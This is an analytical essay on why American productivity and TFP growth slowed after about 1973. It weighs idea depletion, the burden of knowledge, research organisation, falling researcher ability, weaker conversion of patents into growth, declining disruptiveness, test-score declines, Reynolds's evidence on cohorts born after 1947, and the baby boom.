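With λ at 1 and β at 3, research input has to grow three times as fast as technology. If research input grows by 6% a year, technology grows by 2%. If research growth falls to 3%, technology growth eventually falls to 1%. If research input stops growing, technology still advances, but by an ever smaller percentage each year.

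Charles Jones concludes that long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not just on how many there are. The share of people who do research can't rise forever, so growth ultimately depends on population growth. He means the population of all the countries that produce ideas, because a country can use ideas invented elsewhere.

*The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) breaks down the 2% annual growth in American income per head since the 1950s by source. Population growth accounts for only 0.3 percentage points, the rising share of effort that goes into research for 0.7, more schooling for 0.5, better use of people and resources for 0.3, and a larger share of people in work for 0.2. All of these sources except population growth are temporary, much like Cowen's free land and new high schools. If the temporary sources all ended, growth would eventually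 drop to something like 0.3% a year, though that may be a long way off.

Slower growth in research could help explain why TFP has grown slowly since about 2004. Jones notes that US research employment grew by 3.2% a year from 1981 to 2002, but by only 2.1% a year from 2002 to 2014. In Japan, the rate fell from 3.3% to 0.5%. With a β of 3, the American change would eventually lower TFP growth by about 0.4 percentage points, which is close to the measured fall. But the full effect would take decades, and China was adding many researchers over the same period, so slower growth in research is probably a contributor but not the main cause.

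Depletion doesn't explain well why progress slowed around 1973. Schooling and the research workforce kept expanding for decades afterward. Crawford also observes that if depletion were the only force at work, progress would have been fastest in prehistory, when all the easy discoveries were still available. Instead, growth sped up over the centuries as populations grew and more people worked on new ideas. A full explanation therefore needs something that changed in the middle of the twentieth century.

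### New fields and better tools

Any one technology is likely to run into diminishing returns, but people can switch to another. A study of vacuum tubes in the 1940s might have found that improvements were getting harder but would have missed the transistor. Guzey and colleagues think that case studies of existing technologies therefore reveal little about discovery in general. Chips and maize are both mature technologies, so perhaps they were bound to look depleted.

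Nicholas Bloom has said it's fairly obvious that progress in any one field gets harder, and that the real question is whether enough new fields open up to compensate. The estimate for the whole economy therefore matters more than the other cases, because TFP includes the gains from new industries as well as old ones, at least in principle. New fields have kept growth going, but they haven't arrived quickly enough, or been large enough, to keep research productivity from falling across the whole economy.

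New fields, with their own easy discoveries, may explain the revival of growth from 1995 to 2004. On this view, growth comes in waves, with depletion between them. That fits the American record reasonably well, but it makes depletion harder to test, because one can attribute any slow period to an old wave running out and any fast period to a new one arriving.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr is more optimistic. He argues that as science uses up the easy discoveries, it also supplies tools for making harder ones. The telescope opened up astronomy, and X-ray images of crystals helped biologists work out the structure of DNA. Better computers and instruments should do the same for today's researchers.

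Mokyr is surely right that tools help, but research productivity fell over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied even as researchers acquired better ones, including electron microscopes and computers. Their β for the economy already includes whatever help those tools gave. Charles Jones similarly points out that electricity, engines and semiconductors did not push American growth above its trend of about 2% a year for long, although without them it might well have fallen below. Mokyr's argument works only if future tools help more than past ones did, which is possible, but the historical record can't show whether they will.

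### Why 1973?

The equation can be used to estimate how quickly depletion could have slowed growth, using Gordon's figure of 1.89% a year for TFP growth before 1970, with λ at 1 and β at 3. If research input had stopped growing completely in 1973, an assumption very generous to the depletion explanation, growth would have fallen to about 1.5% a year by 1978. It would have taken about 18 years to halve and about 35 years to fall by two-thirds. Actual growth fell by about two-thirds within a few years.

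Even a β of 6 would have needed almost nine years to halve growth, and research input didn't stop growing for long. American research spending levelled off for several years around 1970, as the space race wound down, before rising again. If research input had kept growing at the roughly 4.4% a year of 1950 to 1987, a β of 3 would eventually have lowered TFP growth to about 1.5% a year, well above Gordon's figure of 0.57% for 1970 to 1994.

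Gordon's version of depletion can produce a more sudden slowdown, because it concerns a particular cluster of inventions rather than an average over all research. A household installs its first indoor toilet once, so the gains from plumbing end when the last houses get it. Growth might have dropped sharply if several such gains had ended together around 1970, but they ended at different times, which makes growth slow gradually. By 1940, nearly all city homes had electricity and more than nine in ten had piped water, whereas air conditioning and motorways were still spreading in the 1960s.

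A more plausible explanation is that depletion had been slowing growth for some time, and the energy crisis turned a gradual decline into an abrupt one. Depletion would have continued for another decade or so before oil became cheap again, which could help explain why growth stayed weak.

Effective research input would have had to fall by about two-thirds in a few years to cause the whole sudden drop by itself, assuming λ is 1. The number of researchers didn't fall that fast, and it's hard to see how their quality could have.

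## Whether discoveries got harder or research got worse

Research productivity is a ratio, so it can fall for several reasons. Problems may get harder, researchers may get worse or waste more of their effort, or their inventions may do less for the economy. *Against the burden of knowledge*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares research to a car that burns more fuel without going faster, which could be because it is climbing a hill or because its engine is wearing out.

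The estimate of about 3.4 for the economy's β assumes that advancing technology caused the entire 5.1% annual fall in research productivity. If researchers became 2% less effective each year for unrelated reasons, advancing technology would account for only 3.1 percentage points of the fall, and β would be about 2.1. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) objects that one can always make the equation fit by picking a suitable β for each industry and period. A good fit is therefore not evidence that discoveries got harder.

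### The burden of knowledge

As knowledge accumulates, researchers can either study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn about less, which makes them depend on colleagues. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, illustrates this dependence with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin was perhaps the only person in the world who did.

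The simplest version of the model is an equation:

training time = breadth of expertise × distance to the frontier

If the distance to the frontier of knowledge doubles, a student might train for 25% longer and still cover a field only 62.5% as broad. Longer training alone could have many causes, but if people train for longer and still become more specialised, this strongly suggests that the frontier has moved further away.

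Jones found both trends in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The chance that a solo inventor would switch fields from one patent to the next fell by about 6% per decade. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33, and teams grew in all 36 technological categories. The age figure is the least reliable, because Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they weren't a random sample.

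Inventors start at about age 29 in nearly every field, even though some fields have far more to learn than others. Jones explains this by career choice. If drug research required more years of study than toy design for the same income, fewer people would go into it. So people in deeper fields specialise more instead of studying longer, and they work in larger teams (2.91 inventors per drug patent, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices). Another possible explanation for the similar starting ages is that universities set the length of a degree by custom.

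Jones's *Age and Great Invention* (2008) covers 547 Nobel Prize winners and 286 notable inventors. Their average age at the time of their great achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Some of that rise could reflect an ageing population, so Jones used census data to adjust for the ages of Americans. He estimates that great innovators became active at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000. They didn't make up for the delay by staying productive later in life.

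He calculates that the delay cut an innovator's lifetime potential by 30%, and attributes nearly half of the century's fall in output per research worker to it. That share seems too high. The effects of separate causes multiply, and output per worker fell to 32% of its earlier level, so a 30% cut from the delay would still leave a fall of more than half due to other causes. Without the delay, research productivity measured by percentage growth would still have fallen to about 7.5% of its earlier level, instead of 5%. Narrower expertise presumably lowered it further, but that effect is harder to measure.

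Perhaps institutions lengthened training instead. Young scientists may need more time to build a reputation now that research depends on large grants. Jones points out that prize-winning economists, who rarely need large grants, also got older.

Physics provides better evidence. The ages at which physicists finished their doctorates and made their great discoveries fell early in the century, reaching their lowest point in the late 1920s, just as quantum mechanics became established. The new theory made much of the old knowledge unnecessary, so students could reach the frontier quickly. According to *Scientific stagnation*, the share of prize-winning physicists who did their work by the age of 30 peaked at 31% in 1923 and was close to zero by 2000. A general change in universities or life expectancy wouldn't explain why physics alone had this dip in ages, though it is only one episode in one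 field.

The burden of knowledge combines the two kinds of explanation. It makes researchers start later and know less outside their specialty, much as bad schooling might, but its cause is accumulated knowledge. In Jones's growth equation, the burden is one term in β, added to whatever else makes progress harder. This term is the rate at which expertise narrows as technology advances, multiplied by how much narrowness lowers a researcher's output. If each doubling of technology narrows expertise by 20%, and output falls in proportion, the burden adds about 0.3 to β.

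Good ideas could therefore seem to be running out even if as many remained as ever. But the burden grows slowly, so it can't explain why growth fell sharply within a few years of 1973.

### Organisation and attention

Others think the ideas and talent are still there but science uses them badly. They complain that committees prefer safe projects, that doctoral students have to produce results within a few years, and that nobody can keep up with the literature.

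In a 2014 exchange on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that the main limit on science is how it is organised. The participant estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much, so total output hadn't grown. The proposed explanation was that scientists can read only so many papers and mostly read the ones others already cite, so good work goes unnoticed. If that's right, better organisation could speed up science enormously without anyone getting cleverer.

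One problem with the count is that people who list great advances judge each one against its own period, so they may pick about as many from each period no matter how much scientists discover.

A researcher in the same exchange defended depletion with the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the first experiment, which led to a Nobel Prize, scientists put graphene on a base and attached a few wires. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking two sheets with boron nitride between them without a short circuit, then placing wires precisely and destroying the base. The researcher also questioned the organisational argument because it seems to imply, surely wrongly, that progress would stay the same if science shrank to its size in the 1700s.

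Another participant, who favoured depletion, conceded that all these explanations fit the facts. If scientists born later turn out to be less eminent, the cause could be bureaucracy, the loss of easy problems, or our failure to recognise recent genius, so data on eminence by year of birth can't settle the argument.

The experience of private companies is evidence that bad organisation was not the main cause. Research productivity fell steeply in computer chips and seed breeding, where companies do much of the research and profit directly from the results. These companies have bureaucracies too, but they don't depend on grant committees. If bad organisation had caused an 18-fold waste of effort in chip research, a chipmaker that avoided it would have driven its competitors out of business.

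One advantage of explaining the slowdown by how research is organised is that organisation can change quickly. A government can change how it funds science in a few years, whereas replacing a generation of researchers takes decades. But the change would have had to happen in many rich countries at about the same time and affect productivity quickly.

### More researchers of lower average ability

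If the people best at research become researchers first, a country that expands research has to recruit people who are less good at it, so the average ability of its researchers falls. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the workforce doing research tripled.

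Ekerdt and Wu infer researchers' ability from earnings, since no survey measures it directly. People who leave research for other work earn less than the researchers who stay. Ekerdt and Wu assume that the people who leave had only barely preferred research to other work, so the marginal researcher appears to be weaker than the average one. Researchers' earnings have also become more unequal since 1960, as one would expect if the profession now takes people from a wider range of ability.

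Most of the estimated fall comes from the growth of universities, because the extra graduates were less able on average. It doesn't come from research taking a larger share of graduates, since that share shrank. Bloom and colleagues' method misses much of the effect of university growth because it divides research budgets by an average wage, which weaker graduates also lower. This makes research input look larger than it was.

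A 2026 appendix by Ekerdt and Wu adds evidence that doesn't depend on wages. They compare young Americans first surveyed in 1979 with a group first surveyed in 1997. The future scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied scores on a military aptitude test, while other workers' scores hardly changed. Inventors who began patenting in the 2010s also received about 43% fewer citations early in their careers than those who began in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that a growing burden of knowledge could explain part of this.

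The evidence that average ability fell is fairly good, but the 49% figure is much less certain. Earnings can become more unequal for reasons unrelated to ability. The surveys that follow people between jobs began only in the 1990s, so the estimate for 1960 relies heavily on the model. The model also omits the able women whom universities and employers kept out of science in 1960. Their later arrival would have raised average ability.

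If the estimate is right, it lowers β. Ekerdt and Wu find that correcting for ability makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. Long-run growth is inversely proportional to β, so the correction would reduce a β of 3 to about 1.6. The correction is smaller over a longer period. If ability halved after 1960 but didn't change before then, the 41-fold fall in research productivity since the 1930s becomes roughly 20-fold, and β drops only from 3.4 to 2.8. Both calculations leave β above 1, so there is still depletion after correcting for falling ability.

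It doesn't explain the timing of the slowdown either. A 49% fall over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, or 6% in five years, whereas growth fell by two-thirds.

### Inventions that add less to growth

All the explanations so far assume that growth is a good measure of how many ideas researchers produce. Fort and colleagues test this by measuring the two separately. They matched patents to American private employers of every size from 1977 to 2021, then measured how much research it took to get a patent and how much growth came with each patent.

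"Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas" found no general decline in invention. Patents per dollar of research spending rose, after adjusting for inflation, and so did breakthrough patents and citations by other firms. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% got about 2.6% more patents, and by 2016 it got about 4.8% more. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link didn't weaken. The part of growth that patents don't predict did decline, especially after 2002.

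Earlier studies found falling patents per researcher, but many looked only at manufacturers or listed companies. Fort and colleagues also find a fall among listed companies, at least in the simple count of patents. But those samples leave out a growing share of invention. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents dropped from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s.

These results are hard to reconcile with a β of 3. If every patent adds the same amount to technology, patents per researcher are proportional to A^(1−β), so they should fall as technology advances if β is above 1. They rose, which implies that β is below 1 and that depletion is mild at most.

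The argument depends on patents being a steady measure of ideas, which is doubtful. Firms may patent a larger share of their inventions than they used to, and many important ideas never become patents. Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had become less valuable, their link with growth should have weakened. This is a reasonable answer for individual firms, but less so for the whole economy, because a patent can help one firm take customers from another without raising national output. Patents may also help other firms less than they once did, a possibility that Fort and colleagues raise.

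If they are right, something other than research held growth back. Regulation, weaker competition or slower spread of new methods could stop inventions from raising output. Asterisk's *Ideas aren't getting harder to find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. In that case, the slowdown would be due neither to discoveries getting harder nor to research getting worse, and it would be poor evidence of how hard discoveries are to make.

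Their data begin in 1977, several years after the slowdown started, so they can't show whether invention faltered around 1973. They are more useful for explaining why growth has been slow since the early 2000s.

### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. A disruptive paper makes earlier work less relevant, so later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. When a paper consolidates earlier work, later authors tend to cite both. Their measure, the CD index, is

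CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F, B and R count papers published in the five years after the paper being scored. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 12, the index is (6 − 2) ÷ (6 + 2 + 12), or 0.2. The index ranges from −1 to 1.

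A paper recorded with no references has a B and an R of zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that such entries drove much of the reported decline, as they became rarer when databases improved. Most of the entries were errors. In a random sample checked against the original documents, 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references.

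A bug in plotting software had left nearly a million papers with a score of 1 out of the published charts, although the averages included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also found much the same decline in citation networks whose links had been shuffled at random.

*Nature* published the critique in August 2026 together with a reply. INSEAD, Park's business school, reports that a large decline remains when his team uses the critics' own data and model. The team's earlier response, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), points to similar declines in measures that don't use citations, such as comparisons of texts. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote, lists 105 studies and finds that most also show a decline.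 The critique's title in *Nature*, as listed by Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), now makes the weaker claim that data errors "can partially drive" the decline.

Papers have probably become somewhat less disruptive, but the 2023 figures are not a reliable guide to the size of the decline. Even a large decline wouldn't reveal its cause. Papers would become less disruptive on average if the big discoveries had already been made, if funders avoided risk, or if research attracted weaker scientists. The average could also fall without any loss of breakthroughs if scientists published more routine papers.

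### Telling the explanations apart

All of these explanations predict falling research productivity, but they make different predictions about particular researchers, fields and institutions.

| Main cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Depletion | Equally able and well-funded researchers achieve less in old fields than in new ones |
| Burden of knowledge | Training gets longer and specialties narrower, until a new theory makes old knowledge unnecessary |
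| Worse organisation | Similar researchers working on the same problems get very different results under different funding rules |
| Lower average ability | The best thousand researchers achieve as much as ever, and the decline stops once research stops expanding |
| Weaker conversion into growth | Each researcher produces as many useful inventions as before, but each invention adds less to national output |

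The most informative studies would keep either the researcher or the problem the same. For example, one could follow scientists who move from an old field to a new one. If their output rises, differences in ability between researchers can't be the reason. Comparing different people in the two fields would be less convincing, because new fields may attract the most able researchers.

A funder could test whether the way research is organised affects discovery by randomly assigning similar applicants to either ordinary grants or long grants with few conditions, then comparing their discoveries a decade or more later. A large difference would show that funding rules matter, but the rules would explain the slowdown only if they had also become worse by about 1973.

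## Education and the weaker cohorts born after 1947

Expanding research means recruiting people who are less good at it, but the population they come from may have changed too. Americans born after the Second World War exceeded their parents' schooling by less than earlier generations had, and as teenagers many of them did worse on tests than slightly older students had. Their health was also worse than expected from the earlier trend.

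More years of school, better learning in each year, and special training for gifted children would each raise productivity in a different way, so the loss of each needs a separate test.

### Years of schooling

In 1940 fewer than a quarter of American adults had finished high school, and by 1993 more than 80% had. Economists estimate how much this contributed to economic growth with growth accounting, which divides growth in output among its sources. Charles Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, finds that education added 0.63 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour between 1950 and 1993, just under a third of the total. Average schooling rose by about four years over that period, and studies of wages suggest that each year makes a worker about 7% more productive, which gives a gain of about 28% over the 43 years.

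*The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) uses a broader index of workers' skills, which grew more slowly. It attributes 0.4 percentage points of annual growth from 1950 to 2007 to human capital, or about a fifth of the total.

Fernald and Jones also use data that the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz arranged by birth year. Schooling rises much more slowly for people born after 1950 and not at all for the most recent cohorts.

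A change among the young takes decades to reach the average worker, so the match with a slowdown in 1973 is weaker than it looks. Parman's (2012) lecture slides, *American Economic History*, give figures for the whole workforce.

| Period | Growth of human capital per worker a year | Average years of schooling added over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1915–1940 | 0.50% | 1.38 |
| 1940–1960 | 0.49% | 1.52 |
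| 1960–1980 | 0.59% | 1.93 |
| 1980–2005 | 0.37% | 1.08 |

Human capital grew fastest between 1960 and 1980, the period when productivity growth fell sharply. Workers who retired in those years had grown up before most Americans finished high school, so average schooling kept rising even though young people were no longer getting much more of it than their parents. After 1980 human capital growth was 0.22 percentage points a year lower than before. Labour earns roughly 70% of national income, so this would lower growth in output per worker by about 0.15 points. Schooling therefore helps explain why growth stayed slow after 1980, but not why it fell in 1973.

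Most of this effect shouldn't appear in TFP, except in series that count only hours of work. But education may also affect research by supplying more or better researchers. Jones assumes that the quality of researchers stayed constant, because employers require a certain level of education before they hire a researcher. If he's right, average schooling could level off without making the typical researcher worse.

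Schooling's contribution to growth has kept shrinking. Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels expect it to disappear gradually (*Education, Participation, and the Revival of U.S. Economic Growth*). Jorgenson (2019) cites a ten-year projection in which improvements in the workforce supply only 0.12 percentage points of 1.8% annual GDP growth (*Recent U.S. Economic Performance and Prospects for Future Growth*).

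### Lower test scores

Students can also spend the same amount of time in school but learn less. Test scores in the United States rose for about fifty years, then fell from about 1967 to 1980. The economist John Bishop estimated how this fall affected productivity in *Is the Test Score Decline Responsible for the Productivity Growth Decline?* (1989).

His best evidence comes from Iowa, where about 95% of schools regularly gave their students the same set of tests. The SAT, a national test for college applicants, is less reliable for this purpose because the people taking it changed. An article in the Los Angeles Times (1991) reports that a panel of experts attributed half of the fall in SAT scores to a wider pool of test-takers. Iowa's scores avoid most of that problem and still show a large decline. Students in their last year of high school scored 0.35 standard deviations lower in 1980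 than in 1967, which is equal to about one and a quarter years of school. (The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.)

To convert test scores into differences in productivity, Bishop compared men's results on a 13-question intelligence test with their pay in 1971. Such a short test measures ability with a lot of error, which makes ability seem less important than it is. After correcting for this, he estimated that a man who was one standard deviation more able than another with the same schooling was about 21% more productive. He then followed each year's school leavers through the workforce.

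The effect builds up slowly, because teenagers earn only about 2% of all wages. Bishop found that from 1973 to 1980 the quality of labour grew 0.14 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have if test scores had kept rising. Labour was about two-thirds of costs, so this reduced productivity growth by about 0.09 points a year. Other researchers had left a little over one point of the slowdown unexplained after allowing for causes such as energy prices and regulation. The test scores account for slightly less than a tenth of that.

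Martin Baily had reached a similar conclusion in 1981. He calculated that weaker young workers could explain half of the slowdown between 1968 and 1979 only if those entering work near the end of the period were 40% less productive than their predecessors, a far larger drop than any test showed.

Bishop thought the scores mattered more in the 1980s, when they lowered growth in labour quality by 0.24 points a year. He estimated that by 1987 American workers were 2.9% less productive than they would have been if scores had stayed on the old trend, and he expected the gap to reach 6.7% by 2010 as the affected students moved into better-paid jobs. These figures generously assume that scores would have kept rising at the old rate, which includes a burst of improvement after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Scores might not have kept rising that fast even if nothing had gone wrong.

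Why scores fell is still unclear. According to the Mackinac Center's *What do other researchers have to say about the recent trends*, a 1987 Congressional Budget Office study found some evidence that easier courses, less homework and less demanding textbooks contributed, but none that changes in teachers' qualifications did. *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2017) cites research that attributes some of the growth in American inequality to the deterioration of high schools in the 1970s, when they downgraded vocational courses and stopped letting students specialise before college. Those changes might also have lowered test scores, but they came too late to start the decline.

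In Bishop's data, scores fell more in suburbs than in poor city districts, and they fell in private schools too, so an influx of disadvantaged students can't be the main cause. Able students lost at least as much as weaker ones. The youngest children did not get worse. They started school better prepared than earlier children and kept that advantage until about the age of nine, so the decline seems to have begun after that age.

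### The most able students

A small fall in average ability can greatly reduce the number of exceptional people. The drop among Iowa's school leavers equals about 0.26 standard deviations on a scale for all adults. If ability follows a bell curve and everyone's falls by that amount, the share of people more than three standard deviations above the old average drops from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 1,800. If progress depends mostly on such people, Bishop's method, which adds up the effects on ordinary workers' pay, would greatly understate the damage.

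There is some evidence against this. Bishop combined results from the entrance exams for graduate and professional schools, which future researchers are much more likely to take. The average fell by only 0.12 standard deviations between 1966 and 1980 and had more than recovered by 1986. Part of the fall occurred because a larger share of graduates were applying. Research was also opening to people it had previously excluded. Charles Jones notes that women made up 4% of American inventors in 1976 and 12% in 2020.

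Some people think the best students lost something that exams don't measure. In a 2022 essay, *Why We Stopped Making Einsteins*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued that geniuses became rarer because rich families stopped hiring private tutors to teach their children at home. He meant long conversations with learned adults from an early age, rather than an hour of help with homework. Bertrand Russell was educated this way, and John Stuart Mill's father taught him Greek when he was three.

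The writer Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Hoel on Aristocratic Tutoring* that many great thinkers had no aristocratic tutoring, including Isaac Newton, who went to a grammar school. He added that one-to-one lessons are still common in music but don't seem to be producing more Mozarts. He thought it more likely that good ideas had become harder to find, and that each person stands out less when so many others are working on the same problems.

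Alexander's argument is stronger. A list of tutored geniuses can't show that tutoring made them geniuses, because until fairly recently the children who had tutors also had money, books and free time. A bigger problem for the tutoring explanation is that aristocratic tutoring was already rare by the early twentieth century, and productivity then grew faster than ever for several decades. Basic discoveries may take a long time to affect the economy, but if we assume a long enough delay, almost any earlier change could explain the slowdown.

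### Americans born after 1947

In his 2025 economics paper *The Broad Decline in Health and Human Capital of Americans*, Nicholas Reynolds makes the strongest case that something went wrong for a whole generation. He finds that progress in schooling, men's wages, mothers' health and death rates broke down for Americans born after about 1947, and that the deterioration continued until at least those born in the mid-1960s.

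For wages, he uses surveys from 1979 to 1993 covering 970,479 men aged 25 to 54. For schooling, he uses the same series of surveys up to 2016 and includes women. He measures mothers' health by their babies' birth weight, using records of more than 75 million births, and takes death rates from official statistics for 1975 to 2019.

The difficulty is to tell a weak generation from an unlucky one. Men born in 1960 may have earned less because they had fewer skills, or because they looked for work in bad years. Reynolds starts with a standard model:

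outcome = effect of birth year + effect of calendar year + effect of age + error

This model can't fully separate the three effects, because a person's birth year is always the calendar year minus their age. If wages rise steadily, for example, the data can't show whether each cohort is better than the last or each year is better for everyone.

But they can reveal a sudden bend. People born in 1947 were 32 in 1979 and 46 in 1993. Suppose wages depart from the old pattern for people under 32 in 1979, under 33 in 1980, and so on, up to those under 46 in 1993. A bad year wouldn't cause this, and neither would anything that normally happens at a certain age. The bend follows the same people as they grow older, so it probably has something to do with when they were born.

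In a second model, Reynolds lets the effect of age vary from year to year along a smooth curve. This allows for changes such as a fall in demand for young workers, which would affect people of 30 and 31 about equally. He places the break at the birth year that best fits the data, rather than choosing the year in advance.

| Outcome | Last birth year before the trend changed | Change for each later birth year, relative to the old trend | Gap for people born in 1960 |
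|---|---|---|---|
| Men's median wage | 1947 | 1.6% lower | 19% lower |
| Babies under 2.5 kg, by mother's birth year | 1948 | 0.24 percentage points more | Nearly 3 points more |
| Average weight of babies, by mother's birth year | 1948 | 6 g lower | About 76 g lower |
| Men's death rate | 1947 | 2.8% higher | About 44% higher |
| Women's death rate | 1949 | 2.9% higher | About 38% higher |
| Men's schooling | 1948 | 0.11 years less | About 1.3 years less |
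| Women's schooling | 1950 | 0.07 years less | About 0.7 years less |

The 99% confidence interval for the date of the break includes only 1946 and 1947 for wages, and a single year for every other outcome. Such different outcomes would be unlikely to change course within three years of each other if they had no common cause. Some of the breaks may also have other causes. For instance, many men born in the late 1940s went to college to avoid the Vietnam draft, which makes the schooling of men born later look worse by comparison but doesn't explain the break for women.

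In the simpler model, men born in 1965 had a median wage about 25% below the old trend. Most of that gap may come from expected improvements that didn't happen, so it doesn't mean these men were 25% less capable than men born in 1947. To estimate the absolute change, Reynolds has to assume how wages change with age near the end of a career. Depending on that assumption, the fall from the 1947 cohort to the 1965 cohort is between 2% and 15%.

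He also estimates that without the break, men's median wages would have risen by about 1% between 1979 and 1993, after adjusting for inflation, instead of falling from about $23 an hour to under $21. The weaker cohorts can therefore account for the fall, but something else kept wages from growing much over those 14 years. By contrast, removing the break eliminates the whole stagnation in middle-aged death rates after 1999.

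Reynolds thinks the trouble began in adolescence or earlier, since these cohorts were behind before they started work. SAT scores began to fall with roughly the 1947 cohort. In an earlier draft, *Declining Health and Human Capital of Americans Born after 1947*, Reynolds (2023) adds that the share of young people finishing high school peaked at about 80% in the late 1960s and then fell by 4 or 5 points. The decline affected all regions and, for most outcomes, all racial groups. It did not affect immigrants, which suggests that the cause lay in growing up in the United States.

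The American Economic Association's *Midcentury stagnation in health and education* (2025) concludes that educational decline may have had more to do with changes in the students than with failing schools. Bishop's evidence makes this less convincing. If these children had been harmed in their first few years, they should have started school behind, but they started ahead. Perhaps the harm took longer to show, or affected their behaviour and health more than their early reading. Alternatively, schools or teenage life may have got worse at about the time that something unrelated damaged health.

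Reynolds has not found a cause and says there is "no smoking gun". He considers the baby boom and lead from car exhaust the two most plausible candidates.

### The baby boom

American births jumped in 1946 and stayed high until the mid-1960s. In the simplest version of the theory, baby boomers did worse because there were so many of them. Schools were crowded, parents had less time for each child, and too many young people applied for the same jobs.

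The dates don't fit a simple explanation based on cohort size, because cohorts grew dramatically in 1946 and 1947, but people born in those years still did better than those born before them. In a more complicated version, the later children of the boom had it worst because slightly older people had already taken the good jobs. This fits the dates better but doesn't explain why the later children did badly at school, unless they already expected poor jobs and gave up.

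Birth order is a more promising explanation. As families grew, more children had several older siblings, and such children tend to do somewhat worse. The average birth order rose from 1946 until the mid-1960s, which is close to Reynolds's pattern. He cites estimates that it accounts for about a third of the decline in college completion among white men and a third of the increase in white mortality, which leaves most of the decline unexplained.

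The baby boom could also have slowed productivity without harming anyone. Young workers have less experience, so a workforce produces less per hour when many of them join at once. They have also had little time to save, so firms have less money per worker to invest in equipment. *The Baby Boomers and the Productivity Slowdown* (Vandenbroucke, 2018) simulates an American economy in which only population growth changes, while TFP grows at a constant rate.

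In his model, the baby boom explains 75% of the fall in productivity growth in the late 1960s, but only 25% in the early 1970s and 2% in the late 1970s. The baby boom therefore seems to have caused much of the mild slowdown before 1973 and little of the collapse afterwards. It also can't explain the fall in TFP, because the model assumes there wasn't one, and actual TFP statistics already adjust for the age of workers.

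Vandenbroucke also expects productivity growth to drop by 2.8 percentage points between 2020 and 2040 as the baby boomers retire, but American output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. That doesn't refute a twenty-year forecast, but it hardly supports the idea that the age of the workforce is the main influence on productivity.

The economist James Feyrer studied 87 countries from 1960 to 1990 and found that productivity was lower when a country had many workers under 40. This might explain why several countries slowed together. But Japan's baby boom lasted only about three years, and its growth fell at least as much as America's.

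### Could weaker cohorts have caused the slowdown?

Tyler Cowen had blamed the slowdown on the loss of easy gains, but Reynolds's findings made him reconsider. In a 2024 Bloomberg column, quoted in his Marginal Revolution post *Was the Great Stagnation originally a problem of human capital?*, he noted that the first Americans born after 1947 were just reaching their prime working years in 1971. He wasn't sure that all of Reynolds's claims were true, but wrote that if they were, they would mean a "significant revision in our understanding of 20th century economic history".

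The dates match less closely than they seem to, because few people in the weaker cohorts were leading research when productivity growth collapsed in 1973. The 1947 cohort was 26 that year, and the 1965 cohort, which did worst in wages, was eight. American inventors typically get their first patent at about 29, and a new invention takes further years to raise productivity. Any discoveries these cohorts failed to make would therefore have mostly affected productivity in the 1980s or later. The match is worse still if the slowdown began earlier, and Kendrick, in *Survey of the Factors Contributing to the Decline in U.S. Productivity Growth*, written as the slowdown was unfolding, dates its start to 1966, when the oldest of these people were 19.

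These cohorts could have affected productivity sooner as ordinary workers, and Reynolds's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Wages for people born between 1948 and 1965 were on average about 14% below the old trend, if women's fell short by as much as men's. If these people earned half of all pay by 1993, the quality of labour would have been about 7% lower than expected. With labour at two-thirds of costs, output would have been nearly 5% lower, which would have reduced growth by about 0.24 percentage points a year over the two decades from 1973.

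Annual TFP growth fell by about 1.3 percentage points, so weaker workers might explain a little under a fifth of the slowdown. That share is probably too high because it assumes that the rapid improvement across earlier cohorts would have continued. It also includes the loss from fewer years of school, which counts as less labour rather than lower TFP. Bishop's estimate for the 1970s, which covers only what tests measure, is less than half as large.

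The timing of the recovery in productivity growth also counts against this explanation. Growth recovered between about 1995 and 2004, when people born between 1948 and 1965 were in mid-career and held most senior jobs. If they had been the main reason for slow growth, this should have been one of the worst periods. Steve Jobs, Bill Gates and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, were all born in 1955. Three people are too few to show that their generation was as able as the one before, and Berners-Lee grew up in England, but their work shows that the new technology didn't require a better generation.

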